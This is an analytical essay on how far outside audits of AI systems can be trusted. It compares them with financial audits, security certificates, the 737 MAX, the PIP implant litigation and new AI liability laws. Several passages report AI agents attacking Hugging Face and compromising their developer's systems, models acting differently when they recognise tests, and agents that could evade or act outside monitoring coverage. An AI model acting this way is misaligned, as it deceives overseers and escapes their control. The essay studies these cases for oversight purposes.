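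Anthropic uses two main methods to deal with models recognising tests. It studies records of real work by its own staff, where there is no test to recognise. Those records contain fewer strange or extreme situations, so it still needs artificial tests for those. It also suppresses the internal activity associated with recognising a test and runs the test again. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, but had limited effect on deception and power-seeking. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests. An outside auditor can't use either method without deep access.

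Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore can't be sure what they would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same statement during the real incident, and adding more signs of reality to the transcript did little to change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's stated belief about whether it is in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would act outside one.

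### What inspections of financial audits measure

The PCAOB's inspections of the firms that audit listed American companies are one possible source for a realistic rate of misses. Inspectors review a selection of audits every year, and Part I.A of their reports covers the most serious deficiencies, those where the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

In the 2025 inspections, the combined rate of such deficiencies at the four largest firms was 8 percent, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Deloitte and EY each had 5 percent, PwC 9 percent and KPMG 13 percent. The rates were much higher at two smaller firms, BDO (34 percent) and Grant Thornton (33 percent). Audits of brokerage firms had a still higher rate of 66 percent in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg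 Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

None of these figures measures the share of wrong accounts that auditors missed. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected, but it explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated. An auditor who never checks whether a warehouse contains the stock listed in the books has done a deficient audit, even if all the stock is there. An auditor can also follow all the rules and still miss a clever fraud. To calculate a detection rate, the PCAOB would need to know which accounts were wrong, including the ones nobody has caught.

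In May 2026, METR judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models that automate research was very low. That is a serious criticism of the report, but it doesn't show that the risk was high.

Deficiency rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of audits. The rate for the four largest firms was 12 percent in 2020 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell to 20 percent in 2024, before the drop to 8 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the latest fall. The firms may have improved their work, or the inspectors may have changed theirs. The article calls the PCAOB "strangely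 silent" about any improvement in technique that could explain the fall. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that both the board and its inspection programme were mostly new. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the profession's view, credits the firms with meaningful progress.

The overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors would face the same limit. If the promised tests can't find concealed faults, an auditor could run them all and pass every inspection by the overseer, yet miss every such fault.

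### Strong suits, weak spots and a missing number

Auditors do well when a fault appears in ordinary use. In AuditBench, plain chat reliably exposed models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds. Auditors also do well when they test for a fault somebody has already named, and when the evidence is a written argument whose gaps a careful reader can find.

Auditors do badly when a fault depends on a situation nobody thought to test, when a model hides an ability, or when the signs are scattered over thousands of transcripts and someone has to guess what connects them. They also judge severity poorly, as the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises showed. More staff and computing power will help auditors find scattered signs, but will help much less with situations nobody thought to test. Broken test software and mistakes in analysis can also make auditors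 miss even faults that are otherwise easy to find.

The evidence lacks a detection rate for outside auditors working under their usual contracts, with the access, time and staff they really get. Detection rates for planted faults may be higher or lower than those for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault can leave traces that make it easier to find, while the AISI red team designed its models specifically to evade detection. A useful test would therefore include several kinds of fault, planted in different ways, and report the results for each kind separately.

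Measuring an auditor's error rates would also require more models than anyone has yet given to human auditors. If an auditor found 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 5 percent, the auditor would have to examine 59 sound models without reporting a fault in any of them. At several weeks per audit, no auditor could do this by hand. Automated agents could, but the result would measure only the agents, without the human review of transcripts that raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three in the saboteur test.

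For now, anyone estimating how much a clean report lowers the chance of a fault has to guess the detection rate. A guess of 70 percent may be too low for an obvious fault in a product the auditor has used at length. For a concealed fault, tests so far suggest that 30 percent is a safer guess than 70. At that rate, a clean report lowers an estimated 10 percent chance of a fault only to 7.6 percent.

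## Where the audited and the deployed system differ

A detection rate only helps people who use the system the auditor examined. Even if an auditor finds every fault in a model, customers may still be exposed if the developer sells them a later version, connects it to more tools or switches off a filter for some of them. The deployed system is the model that customers or the developer's own staff use, together with its tools, prompts, safeguards, permissions and later updates. It can differ from the audited system in at least six ways, which the table illustrates with the hypothetical coding agent whose hacking filter an auditor tested 300 times in March.

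| Gap | What the auditor examined | What people may be using |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The model of 3 March | A model that the developer trained further before the April launch |
| Surroundings | A chat window | An agent that can open a customer's files and run commands |
| Safeguards | The model behind its filter | The same model with the filter off |
| Uses | Requests from the public | Long unsupervised jobs inside the company |
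| Population | 300 attempts, all in English | Millions of requests in many languages |
| Time | 3 to 14 March | Whatever the developer is running in June |

Several of these gaps often occur together. For example, the developer's staff may use a newer model with no filter and wider permissions. Small doubts about each gap also add up. If an auditor gives each of the six gaps a 10 percent chance of making a difference, and the gaps are independent, the auditor can be only 53 percent sure that none of them does (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

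It is hard to audit the same version that customers will use, because auditors are most useful before a release, when the developer may still be changing the model. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. Its findings therefore applied to the product customers were using, but they came after the release.

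The same model can behave differently depending on the system around it. Brundage and colleagues mention system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), filters, memory, access to tools, and the rules that route requests to different models. A developer may change the routing rules for only some users or at certain times of day, so an auditor who always connects from the same account at the same hour might never encounter the model that other people get.

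Auditors sometimes want a model's safeguards turned off so they can learn what it can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, was one of the models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack began during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch hacking. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was outside their scope. The incident is therefore strong evidence about Sol without those filters, but much weaker evidence about the version sold to customers.

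An audit can also cover a different use from the one the reader has in mind. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, it looked at dangers that can arise inside a company before release, including whether a somewhat more developed model might pose them. It said it had not assessed the model's alignment, or risks such as misuse, biological weapons and persuasion. A hospital choosing software would have learned almost nothing from this evaluation about its own use.

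The reverse mistake is to judge a company's internal use by its public product. In its report on four developers in February and March 2026, METR concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which nobody could have learned by testing the companies' chatbots. In its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) added that traditional pre-release tests can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

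### Judging the whole from a part

These gaps do little harm if everyone knows about them. They do harm when they lead to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but someone draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors can easily cause such errors unintentionally, because they tend to examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

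Brundage and colleagues describe four ways the audited system can differ from the deployed one. One is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses the others. A frontier developer's other systems may include research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than anything it sells.

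"Configuration drift" is a change in the settings around a model after an audit. If a developer relaxes a filter or enables a new tool, the auditor's conclusion no longer applies to the deployed system, even though the model is unchanged. The same problem occurs if the auditor tested a special set-up without establishing that it matched the deployed one.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm when other software chains together many of its actions over several hours. Judging the system by the model alone can make an auditor too pessimistic as well, since strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model has worrying abilities.

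The last error is to infer that a whole company is secure because its product is. A developer might protect its public service well but leave the computers where it trains and stores its models comparatively exposed. A thief who copied the model could run it without the filters the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

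Their remedy is to judge the company as a whole, using evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be running something the auditor doesn't know about. At AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, the auditor knowingly risks several abstraction errors. An AAL-2 audit rules out more of them, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models.

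Brundage and colleagues argue that abstraction errors are not rare. Their argument, based on how AI companies work, is persuasive, but they have not counted how often such errors happen. Judging a whole company is also difficult because no standard method exists for combining evidence about a filter, a data centre and a safety committee into one conclusion, and they call for research to develop one. Even with a good method, a favourable opinion about a company could mislead a customer such as a hospital, because a company that is careful on the whole can still sell one badly configured product. A favourable opinion about a product can likewise mislead a regulator.

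### Where a security certificate stops

Security auditors have faced this problem for longer than AI auditors, and they deal with it by defining the boundary of the audited system in writing. In a SOC 2 examination, the company's management describes the system under examination, including its software, staff, procedures and data. The accountant then gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

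Suppose an AI company runs its chat product on rented cloud computers. It can choose the "carve-out" method, in which the description mentions the cloud provider but the accountant doesn't examine the provider's controls, so a customer who cares about the data centre has to ask for the provider's own report. It can instead choose the "inclusive" method, in which the accountant examines the provider's relevant controls too. The company also chooses which subjects to include beyond security, such as privacy or whether the service stays available. The report may also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. If a hospital using the product never reads that list, its former employees may keep their access despite the favourable report.

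A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has a scope statement, which may limit it to certain services, departments or offices. In a separate document, the Statement of Applicability, the company lists the security controls it has chosen and explains why it left out any of those in the standard. A certificate for "operation of the customer chat service from the Dublin office" could be accurate without covering the Texas data centre where the company trains its models. The company can still put "ISO 27001 certified" on its home page and not state the scope. A company can also earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, without anyone testing whether a particular model deceives its users.

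These limits are legitimate. An accountant can't examine every supplier of every client, and a SOC 2 report may give a customer exactly the right evidence about who can log into the chat service. But companies normally share the full report only with customers and others who have a reason to see it, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The public sees only a badge, so the company makes its broadest claim to people who can't check what the audit covered.

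### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about the limits of their investigation, so their report is a good example of how much a scope can leave out. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and the last came from OpenAI.

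OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which matches Hugging Face's account and the transcripts. That end date makes sense for an investigation of the attack, but the investigators had to leave out how OpenAI's agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also had to leave out related behaviour that, by OpenAI's account, the agents had shown in training since May. Nearly all of the investigators' transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so their evidence came mostly from the last week of the eighteen-day window.

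They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would want answers to most of these questions more than a detailed history of one week in July.

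On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can reveal how an attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main channel of communication, which brought the total to about 1,300. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish with less than a quarter of those transcripts. The investigators expanded and revised their report considerably after each return visit, but did not manage to rerun some of their earlier experiments on the fuller data.

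To check how complete the larger set was, they took a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main channel. This is a good way to measure coverage that other auditors could copy, but it can't detect activity outside that channel.

The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not experiment on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

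Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spot-checked this analysis but had to defer to it substantially. They caught some serious errors, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data and made-up differences between two groups of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously.

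Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5 percent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they could not rule this out and were not confident they would have noticed. They say they couldn't have covered so much material in the time without AI, which is surely right. But a review of 1,300 transcripts is weaker evidence when an unreliable AI did most of the reading, and the investigators say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can study by hand.

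OpenAI published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues. They did not see the report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Fortune's headline was "OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face". This was accurate, but someone who read only the headline could easily have assumed that the outside investigators had checked OpenAI's account. The investigators' own title was narrower, describing a "brief" investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Their findings support a detailed account of how the agents behaved that week, but give no independent support to OpenAI's claims about what it had repaired.

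### OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covered, and to determine whether agents could in principle disable or get around it. They found several weaknesses.

According to The Straits Times, the auditors assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. When they published their summary on 22 October, the version they had examined was three months old, and readers could not independently tell whether the expansion had removed weaknesses or introduced new ones.

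Outside researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's system, and OpenAI announced that it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the researchers found weaknesses in parts of the system that OpenAI doesn't count as production safeguards.

The researchers estimated that about 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic inside OpenAI from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, CNA reports. The system could have looked at this traffic, but it might not have recognised a dangerous action there. The estimate doesn't cover weaker models or anything customers do.

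Suppose the monitor recognises 90 percent of the dangerous actions in the traffic it covers. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across all traffic, it catches between 68 and 85 percent of them. They may not be, since an agent that wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to act outside the monitor's coverage. If half of the dangerous actions took place there, the monitor would catch only 45 percent of the total, and a coverage figure of 94 percent would not reveal this.

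METR and Redwood used the pilot mainly to test a form of deep access. They said they had not designed it to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Their findings are good evidence that the system had weaknesses in July, but a poor basis for judging how well OpenAI monitors its agents now.

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its approval

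The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX without properly understanding a change to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down on its own. Boeing enlarged the software's role after assessing its safety, and the approval process did not keep up with the change. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that, after the two crashes of 2018 and 2019, investigators suspected that MCAS had reacted to a single faulty sensor.

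The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the aircraft. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe, as well as experts from NASA and the FAA itself. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated the technical details of MCAS during certification to reflect changes to the system, and had not consistently updated its safety assessments. The description Boeing gave the FAA lacked full details of when MCAS would activate and how strongly it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

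AVweb's *Review Panel* notes that nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. This is the mistake of trusting a system because its parts look safe. Engineers can each assess their own part competently while nobody is responsible for asking what the finished system will do when a sensor fails.

According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in overseeing the work, to properly judge how Boeing proposed to certify it.

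The official inquiries differ over whether the FAA followed its own rules. DW reports that the panel found the FAA had failed to apply them and lacked the staff and expertise it needed. In February 2021, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The second conclusion is more troubling for AI auditors because it implies that a regulator can follow its rules and still misunderstand the system, in which case the rules themselves need to change.

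An AI auditor at the lowest assurance level depends on the developer's description much as the FAA depended on Boeing's, but has none of the FAA's legal powers. AI systems also change faster than aircraft types, which airlines may fly for decades. A developer can change a prompt or a filter in an afternoon and may have no duty to tell the auditor.

An auditor can't repeat the whole audit after every change, so someone has to decide which changes matter. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software shows the risk of relying on the developer's paperwork for this, because giving an existing function more power may look like a minor revision. A developer might similarly let an audited coding agent run commands without asking the user first, while keeping the same model, filter and product name.

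## Whether certification shifts responsibility

Suppose the developer lets the coding agent run commands without asking, and an attacker uses it to wipe a company's files. The developer cites the audit it passed in March, but the auditor replies that the audit's stated scope covered only the chat product. Both defenses may be valid, and the company may be unable to recover its loss from either party.

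Certification can shift responsibility legally, if a court excuses the developer or makes the auditor pay. It can also lead the developer's staff to check less carefully, because they expect the auditor to catch what they miss. And the public may trust or blame the auditor instead of the developer, regardless of who is legally responsible. The evidence is best on the legal question, and the most instructive case involves breast implants.

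### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants that surgeons put into hundreds of thousands of women. Such an implant can be sold in the European Union only with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets European rules. For high-risk devices, the manufacturer must first hire a "notified body", a government-authorised certification company. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to National Law Review, the firm's job included auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the implant's design and keeping watch after it went on sale.

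Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* recounts that PIP was found in 2010 to have been using cheap industrial silicone instead of medical grade. TÜV had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and had announced every visit in advance. It had checked the implants' design and PIP's procedures, but had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants themselves. PIP's founder admitted to the police that he had told his staff to hide the fraud from TÜV.

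There is little direct evidence of how patients and clinics understood the mark. But a clinic could not legally have bought the implants without it, and neither the surgeon nor the patient saw TÜV's audit file. They would naturally take a mark on an implant's box to be about the implant itself, but TÜV's work gave them no assurance that anybody had tested the gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was fraudulently using unapproved silicone. An AI auditor can make a similar check by comparing a developer's records of computing power with its declared training runs.

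Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV. In February 2017, the European court ruled that a notified body's role is meant to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether those users could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). It also found that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records (European Court of Justice, 2017). However, a notified body must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

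Schmitt then lost in Germany because she had not shown that TÜV had any such warning. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court again found that TÜV had been negligent.

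After more than ten years of litigation over one certifier and one fraud, a woman's chance of compensation depended largely on where she sued. Meanwhile, the EU changed its rules to require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test product samples. This did more for future patients than the lawsuits could, because it gave auditors a specific duty instead of leaving courts to decide afterwards what a careful auditor would have done.

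In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen discuss what the judgment means for private certification in general. The judgment's most awkward feature for AI is that a notified body's duty to investigate grows once it has evidence of a problem, because an auditor who looks at very little will rarely find such evidence.

### What an auditor owes to strangers

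An auditor that breaks its contract can be liable to the developer that hired it. Customers and victims have no contract with the auditor, so they have to show that it owed them a duty of care. British and American courts are much more willing to recognise this duty when someone has been physically hurt than when someone has only lost money.

The classic case on financial losses is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Touche had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company that had lent the importer money, sued the accountants. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim, because a careless slip could otherwise expose accountants to liability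 "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim to go ahead, because an auditor who claims to know something it doesn't know can be liable even to people who aren't its clients.

Many American states have since adopted a somewhat wider rule for negligent misrepresentation, set out in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this rule, an auditor can owe a duty to a limited group of people if it knows its client will give them the report and knows roughly what they will use it for.

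England's leading case, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), also depended on the audit's purpose. Caparo bought shares in a company called Fidelity and later alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts had shown a profit of about £1.3 million when it had really made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the yearly audit was meant to help shareholders as a group supervise the directors, and the auditor had not undertaken to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

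For physical harm, the main American rule is section 324A of the Restatement. It concerns anyone who undertakes a service for one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect somebody else. If that person is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the third party can sue in any of three situations:

- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party;
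- the client or the third party relied on the service, and the harm resulted from that reliance.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware used this rule to let an injured man sue Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst*, a California court allowed a negligent misrepresentation claim by a woman who had slipped in shoes carrying the Good Housekeeping seal. The court refused to treat the seal as a warranty of every pair, since a shoe with a sound design can still be badly made. Someone who sues an AI auditor over a version of a system that the auditor never tested would face a similar difficulty.

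### A narrow scope clause in court

No court seems to have applied these rules to an audit of a frontier AI model yet, so what follows about the coding agent's auditor is a guess based on the older cases.

Suppose an insurer reads the public summary, writes a policy for a business that connects the agent to its own files, and loses $5 million. *Ultramares* and *Caparo* both suggest that the auditor would owe the insurer nothing, because the auditor didn't know the insurer would use the report for this purpose. The insurer would have a stronger claim if the auditor had agreed to let the developer give this insurer the report for pricing this policy. Even then, the insurer would have to show that the auditor said something false or misleading. A report that plainly excluded the connected agent would probably defeat the claim, but a summary that said only "the agent passed our audit" might not.

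Suppose criminals get attack code past the chat product's filter and use it to disable a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient who has never heard of the auditor. Section 324A could still help the patient, because the injured third party need not have relied on the audit if the developer did. If the developer released the model because the auditor had miscounted its results, the patient would have a serious argument against the auditor.

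If the criminals had instead used the agent connected to a customer's files, the auditor would have a strong defence, because its duty is generally limited to the work it undertook. The patient would have to sue the developer. A scope clause can therefore protect the auditor without reducing the developer's liability. It leaves the patient without a remedy only if the developer can also avoid liability by pointing to the audit.

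Section 324A covers only physical harm to people and property, whereas many cyberattacks cause only financial loss, and it is debatable whether wiped files count as damaged property. American courts have also often held that an inspector takes over a client's duty only if the inspection replaces the client's own checks. An auditor that adds to a developer's testing is therefore less likely to be liable than one whose client has stopped testing, but the auditor may not know whether its client has stopped.

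### When the people inside stop checking

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence that people check less carefully when someone else has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards. Towards the end of the task, those working alone found 4.2 defects on average and those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same amount of time looking, so a manager watching them would not have noticed the difference in attention.

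Unlike volunteers looking at circuit boards, the members of an AI company's safety team are experts and may care a great deal about the result. The audit also usually comes after their work, so it could make them less careful only if they expected it. Boeing and its regulator both missed the flaws in the 737 MAX, but that doesn't show that either was less careful because of the other.

There is also evidence that outside checks make insiders more careful. Polluting plants in Gujarat cut their emissions once their auditors reported honestly, and Anthropic discovered a missed set of transcripts while gathering material for METR. In both cases, insiders expected the outsider to notice problems. A developer that expects the auditor to miss problems doesn't have this reason to look harder, and may still feel reassured by the audit.

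Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers test less once they start using outside auditors. It would be fairly easy to find out. For each major model, a developer could report the staff hours and computing power it spent on safety tests, and the number of serious faults its own staff found before the audit. If those numbers fell after audits began, while models were becoming more capable, the developer would need to explain why.

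Evidence about public trust and blame is mostly anecdotal. Patients in the PIP case sought compensation from TÜV partly because the manufacturer had no money left, so their choice reflects who could pay more than whom they blamed. News coverage can also change a company's claim. *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, a news agency report in The Tribune, described Anthropic as saying that outside monitors do not shift "ultimate liability" away from the companies that build the models. Anthropic had written about accountability and responsibility but had not mentioned liability, the word that would matter to someone seeking compensation.

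### What the new laws give an audited developer

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it has taken a specified step, such as passing an audit. California considered a very generous one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces successive versions of the bill, which first proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been an affirmative defence, meaning that the defendant could win even if the claimant proved everything in the complaint. Going by the summary's wording, the only condition was that the model had been certified at the time of the injury.

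Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have overcome the presumption with evidence of carelessness, but the company would have held most of that evidence.

The law the governor signed in September 2026 contains neither protection. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit followed one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Because the clause refers to an audit being performed and not to its result, the court would still have to ask what the auditor examined and found. A developer also doesn't become liable merely because it failed to follow one of those standards.

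American courts generally treat following industry practice as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm. The owners argued that few tugs carried working radios, but the court held them liable because a whole industry can be careless. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow an accepted audit standard and still be negligent if the standard ignored an obvious danger.

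The final version also narrows what auditors check. An earlier draft defined an audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The signed law refers instead to the developer's internal controls, processes or systems. In court, a clean audit would therefore be better evidence of how the company was run than of whether the model was safe.

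California doesn't require an audit before a model is released. The law says it is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and a state agency must display a similar statement prominently on its website. AB 1405, which the governor signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A listing would be evidence about the auditor, not about any model it had examined.

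Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls this requirement the law's main difference from similar laws in California and New York. The yearly audit isn't tied to any particular release, so the developer still decides whether to release a model. Unless a statute provides otherwise, an Illinois court would presumably treat a clean audit as one piece of evidence, as California does.

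The FRONTIER Act, pending before a House committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), would go further than either state. It would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

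The developer would still decide whether to release a model or use it internally. But the verifier would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to giving approval than to reporting a finding. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use by emergency order.

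The bill contains a safe harbour for verifiers but not for developers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. A verifier that had followed its obligations under the Act could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

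The immunity would have some odd results. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. On a plain reading, a verifier could be liable for negligence over an accident that could have hurt at most ten people, but immune if the same negligence contributed to a disaster. If an AI-driven attack destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier even if it had deliberately falsified its report.

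There is a reasonable case for protecting verifiers. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and sensible organisations might not apply for a licence if they were required to pay. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that the government could hold verifiers accountable by revoking their licences. The bill would require revocation if models a verifier had assessed turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception rewards honest warnings, but it also gives verifiers a reason to protect themselves by recommending far more changes than they think necessary.

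The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to use qualified, independent external evaluators when assessing the most serious risks. There are some exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has looked for an evaluator and not found one. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead, although the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. Following the code helps a developer show the Commission that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

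Following the code does not give the developer a defence against an injured customer's claim. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. Under these rules, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A clean audit is of limited use against such a claim, because it is mainly evidence that the manufacturer was careful.

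| Rule | Must the developer have an audit? | Who decides on release? | Does a clean audit reduce the developer's liability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | It is relevant evidence but not conclusive |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | Probably only as evidence of care |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The bill provides no reduction |
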